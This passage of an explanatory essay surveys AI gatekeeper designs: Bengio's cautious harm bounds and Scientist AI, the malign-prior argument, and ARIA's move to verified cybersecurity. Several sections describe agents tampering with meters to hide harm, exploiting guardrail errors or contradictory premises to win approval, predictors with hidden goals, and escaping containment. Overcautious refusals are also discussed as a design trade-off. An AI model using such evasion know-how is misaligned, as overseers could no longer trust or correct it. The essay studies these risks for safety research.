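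The theorem gives little help at those settings. Each of the 1,024 theories has a prior of about 0.001, so a 90% guarantee requires α below 0.1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0001. If α is above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing.

A gatekeeper with α = 0.0001 would be extremely cautious. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories are in the set, including those in which every feature of a given arm adds to the reward. A typical arm has five features. Its chance of exploding is about 14% averaged over the theories, but about 82% under the worst theory. At a threshold of 10%, only arms with two features or fewer would pass. About 57% of episodes have no such arm, so they would end before the agent did anything.

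Evidence would shrink the set slowly. If two theories differ by 1 in an arm's average reward, the evidence takes about 18 pulls of that arm, on average, to favour the true one by 10,000 to 1, and an episode has at most 25 pulls. The agent also gets no direct evidence about the arms it may not pull.

A more realistic problem would involve far more theories. With a million equally weighted theories, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below one in ten million. If the priors are unequal, nobody can calculate the required α, because it depends on the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true. The experiment is consistent with the mathematics, but it does not show that the cautious set works better than a plain average at settings where the agent can get anything done.

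### If the true theory is missing

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. This assumption is easier to satisfy than the demand for one correct model, but Dickson's objection to ARIA's plan still applies. If no biologist has thought of the way a new virus spreads, that mechanism may be missing from every theory on the list.

A gatekeeper can become confident in a wrong theory when the right one is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two available theories, one that it is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. A fair coin could easily land on heads 210 times in 400 tosses, but that result favours the 60% theory by 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. After more tosses, the evidence may favour the 40% theory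 just as strongly, and the posterior never settles on either.

With independent data, the posterior moves towards the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall. For a power grid, those theories could describe ordinary days well and storms badly. A gatekeeper would then make wrong predictions with high confidence in the conditions where blackouts occur.

In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested how well a similar rule works when the true world may be missing from the candidates. Their gatekeeper lets a software agent act only if the action is safe in every "world" the gatekeeper still treats as plausible. For example, the folder the agent wants to delete may hold only temporary files in one world, but be in use by colleagues in another. Each simulated task had three to six candidate worlds. When the true world was always among them, 2.6% of tasks ended in an unsafe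 action. When the researchers left it out about 10% of the time, the figure rose to 10.1%.

The gatekeeper still found an action to approve in every task, because a wrong action could look safe in all the remaining worlds. The tasks were artificial and the researchers wrote the safety rules by hand, so the percentages may not carry over to real agents. But the same problem applies to any gatekeeper that treats agreement among its theories as evidence of safety.

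One remedy is to make the list of candidate models as broad as possible. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still require the list to include a correct model. They argue that it will, because their candidates can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model. This makes an omission less likely, but it makes the guarantee harder to secure. Their prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory, so a complicated true theory would start with a very small prior, and the cautious set would need a very small α to be sure of keeping it.

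Another line of research plans for the worst case instead of averaging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents whose hypotheses can leave some unknowns without a probability, as Dalrymple's world models can. The agent picks the policy with the best result in the worst case that its hypotheses allow. This can help when each theory is incomplete, though the hypotheses still have to cover the worst case.

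### Defining harm and protecting the record

In the mathematics, harm is a variable that is either true or false. Developers do not have to define it formally, but they must provide data that contain information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce such data to future work.

They would like people to be able to state the safety specification in ordinary language, and list this as one of six open problems. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so an AI would have to learn what the words mean. If a phrase is ambiguous, different theories could contain different readings of it. For example, "blackout" might or might not include a drop in voltage that shuts down hospital equipment. A gatekeeper with both readings in its cautious set would refuse actions likely to cause such a drop. This is an advantage over a single written specification if the right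 reading is among the candidates.

An agent that disabled the meters to hide a blackout would also distort the posteriors. Suppose two theories differ only in whether harm means a blackout or a blackout recorded by the meters. As long as the meters work, both theories predict the same readings, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

After a hidden blackout, the record shows no harm, as the theory about recorded blackouts predicted. If the theory about real blackouts gave such a record a probability of only one in a thousand, its posterior falls about a thousandfold relative to that of the other theory. It could then drop out of the cautious set, and the gatekeeper would then ignore any blackout that the meters missed.

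Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first instance of tampering. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set as long as the record has never failed. If the theory about real blackouts also counts tampering as harm, its estimate of the risk will be high for any action that would disable the meters, and the gatekeeper will refuse the action. Averaging the theories' estimates might not block it. If that theory had 5% of the posterior and the other theory assigned no risk, the average risk for an action certain to disable the meters would be 5%, below the 10% threshold.

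This protection has to work the first time, because successful tampering would make the evidence count against the right theory. It also requires a theory that identifies which actions would tamper with the record. For example, an agent might corrupt the meters through a software update that looks routine.

### Building the oracle

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, expected readers to object that obtaining a Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and that getting its harm estimates might require AI systems to reveal what they really know. He agreed, and thought Bengio probably would too. He saw the paper mainly as an update on Bengio's research plans and on where the guarantees in those plans might come from. He described the goal as closer to a safety case that includes proofs than to a formal proof of safety. That is a fair description of the result, which shows what a gatekeeper could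 do with good posteriors but leaves open how to get them.

Exact calculation was possible for the slot machine because it had only 1,024 theories. With 40 features instead of ten, there would be about a trillion. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate posteriors quickly while an agent waits. Bengio is encouraged that such estimates can approach the exact posteriors with more computing power and no more data. In that respect, a more powerful oracle would be safer, but more computing power cannot correct the exact posterior if the available data happen to favour a wrong theory.

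The gatekeeper also has to find the most cautious theory in the set. Sampling theories in proportion to their posteriors works badly for this, because the important ones may have low posteriors. For each decision, the gatekeeper would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior of 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for cautious theories directly.

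A complete theory of a power grid and everything that affects it may be too large to handle. People facing a risky decision usually think of partial stories about what could go wrong, such as a cracked insulator that fails once the load shifts. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from such partial explanations. If they succeed, they could also weaken the assumption about the true theory, because the list would no longer have to include one model that is right about everything.

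Finally, a neural network's estimates will contain errors, and even small ones can change the gatekeeper's decision. If the network gave the cracked-insulator theory a posterior of 0.04 instead of 0.1, a gatekeeper with α = 0.05 would drop the theory and approve the switch. Since an agent might learn to exploit such errors, the gatekeeper would need a safety margin. Nobody has yet shown how large the margin should be.

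### Reducing unnecessary refusals

The remaining open problem is overcaution. Some theories fit any amount of data yet wrongly predict that harmless actions are dangerous. For example, a theory might match every past reading on the grid but predict a collapse the first time anyone switches off a particular line. Only switching off that line can refute the theory, and the gatekeeper forbids that action.

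Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026; Cohen also co-wrote the 2024 paper) develops this idea for an agent that restrains itself. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a huge loss, −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has reason to avoid anything unfamiliar, which could improve them only a little but might bring that loss. When the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, takes over. Mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them without exploring on its own.

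Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause any given event that a short program can recognise. So if the mentors never cause a certain kind of disaster, neither will the agent. The mentors only have to know a safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one.

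But the L that the proof requires doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the disaster, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative. The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's candidates. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined. Since the agent treats good and bad surprises alike, it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint.

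A gatekeeper can sometimes avoid refusing an action by asking for more information. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, the gatekeeper could make up to two harmless checks, such as finding out who owns a folder, and it chose those most likely to settle whether an action was safe. The agent completed 44.7% of its tasks without checks and 97.4% with them, while the rate of unsafe actions barely changed. For a power line, the equivalent would be sending someone to inspect the insulator. Such checks can't help when the only way to refute a theory is to take the dangerous action.

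In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues replace the most cautious theory's harm estimate with one from the whole posterior. Their new guardrail compares this estimate with the one for giving no answer. In the power line example, it would start from the 5.2% average, in which the cracked insulator has only a 10% weight. This should lead to fewer unnecessary refusals, but it loses the cautious set's protection when an improbable theory is true.

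## 2025: Scientist AI, a predictor without goals as the gatekeeper

The harm bounds of 2024 assumed an oracle that could weigh theories against the evidence, and nobody knew how to build one for the real world. In February 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors published a plan for building one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain and predict events without goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one". One of its main uses would be as a guardrail for AI agents.

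He founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal, to build it. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June, with more than 15 researchers, and said it had chosen to be a nonprofit to insulate its work from market and government pressure. It had $30 million in backing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). The donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of former Google head Eric Schmidt.

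### Two parts with separate jobs

Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the range of things it can do. Taking away any one of them would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities.

They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that learns only to give accurate probabilities has none. But if that program's training counts mistakes about one category twice as heavily as mistakes about another, it does have a goal, even though it still only gives probabilities.

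The first part of Scientist AI is a world model that generates competing theories. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, with causal links between them. The second part is an inference machine, a neural network that answers any question by estimating the average of the theories' answers, weighted by each theory's probability given the data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the board game Go to explain the separation. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo practised on games it generated from the rules until it could beat the best human players. The inference machine would likewise practise on cases that the world model generates, including dangerous ones too rare to appear in any record.

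However, the rules of Go are known and correct, whereas Scientist AI would have to learn its theories, and an error in them would affect every practice case. Bengio and his co-authors compare searching for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They would start the search with every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so it would at least not miss known science. So far, researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories about narrow subjects.

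The theories also have to separate what people say from what is true. Suppose an engineer emails that a power line is safe to switch off. Scientist AI would record only the fact that the engineer wrote this, and would treat the line being safe as a possible cause of the email. If 90% of lines are safe, and engineers write such an email for 95% of safe lines and 60% of unsafe ones, the email raises the chance that this line is safe from 90% to only 93%. A language model that imitates engineers would learn to write the email, which is a different skill from judging whether the line is safe.

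### Checking an action against an ambiguous rule

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would first use its world model to list plausible readings of the safety rule. Its inference machine would then estimate the chance of the agent's action violating at least one of them. If that chance is above the harm threshold, the guardrail would reject the action.

Suppose the rule for an electricity grid is "never cut off vulnerable customers", and the agent proposes to cut off one street for an hour of repairs. The rule doesn't define "vulnerable". The world model might offer three readings, each broader than the one before:

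| Who counts as vulnerable | Chance that people meant this | Chance that the action breaks the rule, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and care homes | 65% | 1% |
| The same, plus people who rely on medical equipment at home | 30% | 5% |
| All of these, plus anyone over 75 | 5% | 90% |

An action that violates a narrow reading also violates the broader ones, so the chance of violating at least one is 90%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action.

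Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and his co-authors describe averaging over the readings instead. The average risk is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6.7%, so the guardrail would approve. Choosing between the two rules is the same as choosing between the most cautious theory and the average over the posterior. The stricter rule also depends on which readings count as plausible. If the guardrail ignored readings with less than a 10% chance of being the intended one, it would drop the broadest reading, put the risk at 5% and approve.

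After a refusal, the guardrail could ask a person which reading they meant, or hand over to a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits. But the right reading has to be among the candidates, as with "blackout" in the 2024 work. If the world model had no information about home dialysis, every reading might leave those patients out.

The inference machine's designers want it to report how large its errors might be, so that the guardrail can include a safety margin. If the machine puts the risk at 8% but could be wrong by four percentage points, the guardrail should act as if the risk were 12%. The machine could also spend longer on difficult cases, generating arguments about what might go wrong before it estimates the risk.

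### Premises that cannot be true

A question to the guardrail has a premise, such as "the line is off", and asks how likely something is given that premise. By definition,

P(blackout | premise) = P(blackout and premise) ÷ P(premise).

If the premise contradicts itself, for instance by describing a power line that is switched off and carrying 50 megawatts, this is zero divided by zero. Every answer then fits the training objective equally well, so training gives no reason to expect a sensible one. An agent seeking approval for something harmful could look for such questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes that the guardrail reject them.

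Very improbable premises cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a premise has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and a blackout follows in half the cases where it is. The joint probability is 0.5 in a million. If the network underestimates it by 0.4 in a million, the answer falls from 50% to 10%. The guardrail would also reject premises whose probability is below some small threshold, especially if harm could result.

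That limit will be hard to set. If a grid has 1,000 meters, each with ten equally likely readings, a full description of the readings has a probability of 1 in 10^1000 even on an ordinary day. A fixed limit would reject that description, so the guardrail would need some way to distinguish a surprising premise from one that is only detailed.

### An interim version

Training Scientist AI from scratch would take years, and dangerous agents might arrive first. Bengio and his co-authors therefore planned to start by further training an existing language model to produce short explanations of how a request could lead to harm, and then to estimate the probability of that harm.

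A language model normally assigns probabilities to words rather than to events. It might give "blackout" a 4% chance of coming next, "outage" 3% and "power cut" 2%, but none of these is the chance that the power goes out. The adapted model would have to turn a sentence into a statement that is either true or false, then estimate the chance that it is true.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes the larger plan but supports building this version. However, that version starts with a model trained to imitate people, so it lacks most of the protections against hidden goals that the full design is meant to have.

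### Why its designers expect no goals

An AI trained by reinforcement learning can earn more reward by changing its surroundings. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and training would change only its internal parameters, so it would gain nothing during training from making the world easier to predict. This argument is strong for a single training run but weaker over several versions, because later data would describe a world in which people had acted on earlier answers. If developers kept whichever version predicted that world best, they could end up favouring versions whose answers had made it more predictable.

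Fixed data can still be full of text that expresses people's goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that anyone could train the system without human writing, and argues that training on such writing leads back to a model that can play a malicious character. Bengio's answer is to record who said what, so that a threat in an old email becomes evidence about its writer rather than text for Scientist AI to continue. This should help if text can be reliably converted into evidence, but the 2025 paper gives no tested method for doing so.

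Scientist AI is also meant to keep no memory between questions. Each question goes to a fresh copy, and the same question always gets the same answer, so the system cannot pursue a plan over several days. However, a user can supply a memory by pasting earlier answers and new observations into a question, which the paper describes as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A guardrail needs some history anyway, because it has to know what an agent has already done to keep a running total of the risk.

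Each consistent question also has a single correct answer, given the data and the prior, so the predictor cannot choose among correct answers to serve a hidden goal. But a real network would only approximate that answer, and two networks with equally small errors could be wrong on different questions.

When people react to a prediction, more than one answer may also be correct. Suppose Scientist AI forecasts tomorrow's chance of a power shortage and the grid company publishes the figure. If the figure is below 50%, people carry on as usual and the chance of a shortage is 5%. If it is higher, people charge their cars and batteries, and the extra demand raises the chance to 80%. Either 5% or 80% would be accurate once published, so a system with a hidden goal could pick whichever served that goal without making a false prediction.

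*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* deals with this by asking Scientist AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the example, that makes 5% the only correct answer. A second copy of Scientist AI could check whether releasing the answer would cause harm, without being able to change the answer.

This makes forecasts less useful when people need to know how others will react to them. It matters less for a guardrail, because a guardrail predicts what would follow if an action went ahead and usually sends its verdict only to the software that allows or blocks the action. However, the supposition has to be consistent with the data. If the data contain news reports about Scientist AI, asking what would happen if it did not exist again means dividing zero by zero.

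Two 2026 papers take other approaches. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor also forecast the effects of its own answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* describes a guardrail that considers a range of probabilities and bases its decision on the highest. In the example, that would be 80%, so no choice between probabilities would be needed.

### Theories with hidden agendas

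The world model might also contain a theory that predicts well to serve its own goals. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised prior in which theories are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Scientist AI's prior favours short theories in the same way.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail. A very short program can describe a simple universe and run it for any length of time. Intelligent beings might evolve there and work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions of our observations, so that the program gained weight, and switch to a false prediction when a decision mattered to them. For a gatekeeper, the false prediction could be a low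 estimate of harm for a disastrous action.

Bengio and his co-authors reply that an agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten.

If the agenda were an addition to an honest theory, the ten bits needed to describe it would be a good defence. Suppose the honest theory gives an action a 50% chance of harm and its copy with an agenda gives 0%. If both have predicted the past equally well, their weights stay at 1,024 to 1 and the weighted average is 49.95%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would still block the action. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so if every one described a different agenda, their combined weight could equal that of the honest theory. Even then the average would be 25%, well above the threshold.

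But in Christiano's argument the agenda needs no extra code, because, as Xu points out, the beings come up with their strategy themselves. The comparison is then between the length of the honest theory and that of a program that specifies the beings' universe and how to read its output. Xu guesses that specifying such a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the observations around an important decision take up at least a million bytes. If the beings' program were ten bits shorter than the honest theory, the factor of 1,024 would favour the beings' program. The average in the example would fall to about 0.05%, and the guardrail would approve the action.

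Taking the most cautious estimate wouldn't necessarily help. As long as the honest theory stayed in the cautious set, the other theory could only cause unnecessary refusals. But if the odds against the honest theory were 1,024 to 1, its posterior probability would be about 0.1%, and most sets that allow an agent to do anything useful would exclude it.

A better reply in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is that Scientist AI has limited computing power. The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run, but Scientist AI would predict poorly with any theory that took too much computation to use, so that theory would lose weight. No real computer could simulate a universe until it produced a civilisation, so the original scenario is very unlikely in practice.

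A compact reasoning program could in principle predict well, fit the computing budget and have aims of its own. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant accepts that a theory with an agenda must run a more efficient algorithm than the system using it, but says such differences in efficiency are common. Nobody has shown that Scientist AI's search would find such a program.

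Researchers still disagree about the argument. Cole Wyeth used to think that a good prior would not be vulnerable to such an attack, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he partly changed his mind in April 2025. In any case, the prior governs only the theories, so we can infer little from it about what might develop inside the neural network that does the averaging. In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. He and his colleagues developed this idea into a formal argument in 2026.

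### Learning causes without acting

A gatekeeper has to predict what an action will cause, and records of the past can be misleading about causes. Suppose a grid operator has records for 1,000 nights and wants to know whether switching off a line is dangerous:

| Nights | Number of nights | Blackouts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line off, calm weather | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Line on, calm weather | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
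| Line on, storm | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |

The overall blackout rate was 0.5% with the line off and 2% with it on. It was lower with the line off only because the operators never switched it off in a storm. In calm weather, the rate was twice as high with the line off. A gatekeeper that relied on the overall rates might approve switching off the line in a storm, although the records include no such case.

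*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes this a central objection, arguing that a system cannot find the correct causal model without either taking actions or making assumptions about causes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes the same principle to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the grid example, an assumption is easy to find because everyone knows that weather affects both blackouts and the operators' decisions. One commenter replied to the critic that there are other useful assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on people's descriptions would be indexing existing knowledge and would not be a scientist.

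A guardrail would already be valuable if it indexed existing knowledge well. The data would also include reports of experiments, which contain the effects of real interventions. The objection is more serious for actions nobody has tried, and a very capable agent is likely to propose some. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that learning causes from passive observation is much harder than learning them by intervening.

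Scientist AI's designers would have people carry out the interventions. The system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, a guardrail would reject the dangerous ones, and scientists would run the rest and add the results to the data. This answers the objection in principle, but the system's suggestions would then influence what it learns next. Bengio and his colleagues recognise that an AI in this position might tamper with the source of its information, and they would rule out experiments that allow it to do so.

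### Keeping up with the agents

The same critic expects Scientist AI to always lag behind AI systems that can explore for themselves. This matters more for a guardrail than for a research tool, because Bengio's design requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. The guardrail also has to predict what the agent will do after each approved step. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can infer an AI's choices in new situations from its past behaviour, even if a consistent world model guides those choices.

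Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some harmful outputs will get past any efficient external filter, even one that runs longer than the AI it checks. They also ask why anyone would use an untrusted agent if an equally capable Scientist AI were available at a similar cost.

The theorem shows that such outputs can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents produce them. Companies are already building agents and may not stop, and Scientist AI would need extra software before it could do an agent's work. These points partly answer the question about cost, but an operator would still have to pay for two very capable systems, while a competitor who skipped the guardrail would pay for only one.

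In April 2026 Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the approach need not cost more than current training, since it could reuse most of the same techniques and data. He also thought it might produce a more capable AI. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, AI companies would presumably be investing in the approach. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing with one another to try a different method.

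By then LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would need billions. Bengio hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. In January he had told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He meant that it was possible, but critics worried that it would come too late.

### Agents built from a predictor

A predictor without goals can still give answers that serve someone else's goals. The critique *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking it how to cure cancer, where the most promising answer might be to build a powerful agent and give it the job. A simple program could also repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do next and carry out each answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this risk and proposes that another copy of Scientist AI check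 the questions and answers, but says that preventing misuse will also require security measures and laws.

Bengio himself now wants to build an agent from the predictor. He told Wiblin that his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on AI without agency, when the demand was for agents. The new agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions based on those estimates. Bengio believes a modified form of training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

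The guarantee would cover harm the AI causes because of goals nobody gave it, but not harm from goals people give it deliberately. Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. By 2026 he thought a small group was probably more likely to use AI to seize power than people were to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he thought he had found a way to prevent such an accident.

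## November 2025 to 2026: ARIA changes course as AI-written proofs become cheap

Dalrymple's original plan set aside £18 million for one organisation to adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper's needs. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, he ended the competition for that money. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as programme director, and in May 2026 she published a new thesis that put cybersecurity first. During the same year, AI systems began to write formal proofs of a size that had once taken experts years. It remained hard to decide what to prove, even though finding a proof had become much easier.

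### Why ARIA changed its plan

Dalrymple explained his decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also exceeded his forecasts. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop, and he thought he would probably have turned down every applicant. The £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, went to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

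His forecast came true for proof search. It is less convincing for another of the organisation's jobs, training an agent's neural network until a verifier could check it. AI companies profit from models that are better at code and mathematics but gain little from networks that are easier to verify, so the skill of training such networks may not develop without dedicated funding.

Ammann also gives a political reason. The original programme was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a gatekeeper, and she thinks international agreement on this is now less likely to come in time. ARIA adds that rapid progress disproved one of its working hypotheses, that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper protects people only from the agents behind it. If an attacker can use an equally capable model with no gatekeeper, the people running a power grid need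 software that the model can't break into. Ammann therefore changed the programme's main aim from restricting how people deploy AI to making society harder to damage.

This also explains the choice of cybersecurity. Dalrymple had left it out in 2024 because he thought AI researchers already accepted that verified software was possible. In the interview he said AI might change society sooner than he had assumed, and software projects give feedback faster than physical ones. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now cross the public internet.

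### What remains of the gatekeeper

Ammann's thesis keeps most of the technical parts. World models can still contain both probabilities and unknowns with no assigned probability. A specification can still cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and a certificate is still the evidence that a system meets the specification. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and wants one certificate to cover all three. Separate certificates could miss a failure at the handover, for example if the monitor reacts correctly but too late for the backup to recover.

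She is less ambitious about scientific models, such as models of epidemics. There the verifier might have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. Such a check would be useful to scientists, but a gatekeeper could not rely on the model to limit harm, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

Certifying a large system also means combining certificates for its parts. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of ARIA's theory projects, address this in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (April 2026). Ammann lists the paper among the works behind her thesis. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system must settle at its target. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee about its own behaviour that holds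 as long as its neighbours behave in a certain way.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose two neighbouring regions of a grid have separate controllers. Let x be the first region's deviation from the target frequency, and y the second region's:

rate of change of x = −2x + y

rate of change of y = −5y + 4x

The first region uses x² as its Lyapunov function. The rate of change of x² is 2x(−2x + y), which is negative whenever the first region's deviation, x, is more than half the size of the second's, y. The same calculation with y² guarantees that the second region's deviation shrinks whenever it is more than 0.8 times the size of the first's. So whichever deviation is larger must be shrinking, and both die away. Engineers can combine the two guarantees using only the numbers 0.5 and 0.8, without looking inside either controller.

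If the second controller reacted more strongly to its neighbour, with 12x in place of 4x, each region would still settle when the other stayed at its target, so each controller would pass a test on its own. But the second region's threshold would rise from 0.8 to 2.4, and together the two deviations would grow without limit. The combined proof works if the product of the two thresholds is below 1, and this change raises the product from 0.4 to 1.2.

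Combining proofs also saves computation when the controllers are neural networks and the checker has to divide the possible states into small regions. Suppose a grid has five regions with two variables each, and the checker splits every variable into 100 intervals. Checking the whole grid at once means 100^10 combinations, too many to check in practice. If the checker takes one region at a time, with a third variable for the neighbours' influence, there are only 5 × 100³, or five million. This works only if the models include every way the regions affect each other. If two regions' controllers rely on the same telephone network and neither model includes it, the combined proof will not cover the network's failure.

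### What the funded teams have delivered

ARIA funded nine teams to prepare applications in industry, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the second phase, in which some of the teams would have built working products. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

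SAILS, the team that ARIA describes in most detail, works on medicine supply chains. Its members interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the uses of safeguarded AI that looked most promising. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test products. A world model needs this groundwork, but the team is still far from having a gatekeeper that approves or blocks real shipments.

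As of November 2026, ARIA's account of the programme mentioned no gatekeeper in live operation and no comparison between a certified controller and an uncertified one. Dalrymple had planned to use such a comparison to answer the claim that verifiable AI could not compete. In its call for application teams, ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". The original idea remains untested by that standard because ARIA changed course before anyone could try it.

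The work on foundations has continued. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven of the 22 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications should reflect what society wants. One works on methods for combining different people's safety preferences, and another on public deliberation about specifications. These teams address questions that cannot be settled by proof, such as whether one extra percentage point of blackout risk is acceptable.

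The new money, £22 million, has gone to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. ARIA planned for the projects to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, so they are still at an early stage.

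The red team makes this a better test than the simulation in Dalrymple's original plan, because an attacker can use anything that works on the real software, including whatever the model leaves out. A verified component for containing agents would also help a gatekeeper enforce its verdicts, since an agent that escaped its container could ignore a refusal.

### Proofs too long for people to write

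ARIA's bet on cybersecurity depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to write proofs. The standard example of how much work this used to take is seL4, a small operating-system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per working day. To show that AI was changing this, ARIA's call cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, the AI had to write a program and a proof that the program was correct. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

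Much larger results followed in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. They turned each test into a formal claim about every permitted input, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

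In November, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents did something similar for the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. No team of people could write proofs this long at a reasonable cost, and nobody has to read them because a small program checks every step.

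Proof search is therefore no longer the main obstacle for much ordinary software, but physical systems are harder. Ammann warns in her own thesis that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She hopes instead that AI can train a second neural network to act as the certificate, such as a Lyapunov function that nobody could write by hand, and that a small checker can then confirm it. Neither the library proofs nor the Signal proof concerns this kind of system.

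Taking days to find a proof may be acceptable when approving a controller in advance, but a gatekeeper that checks individual actions on a grid may have only seconds. It would have to prepare most of its proof beforehand and keep a backup controller ready in case the rest takes too long.

### Why theorems are easier to trust than models of a grid

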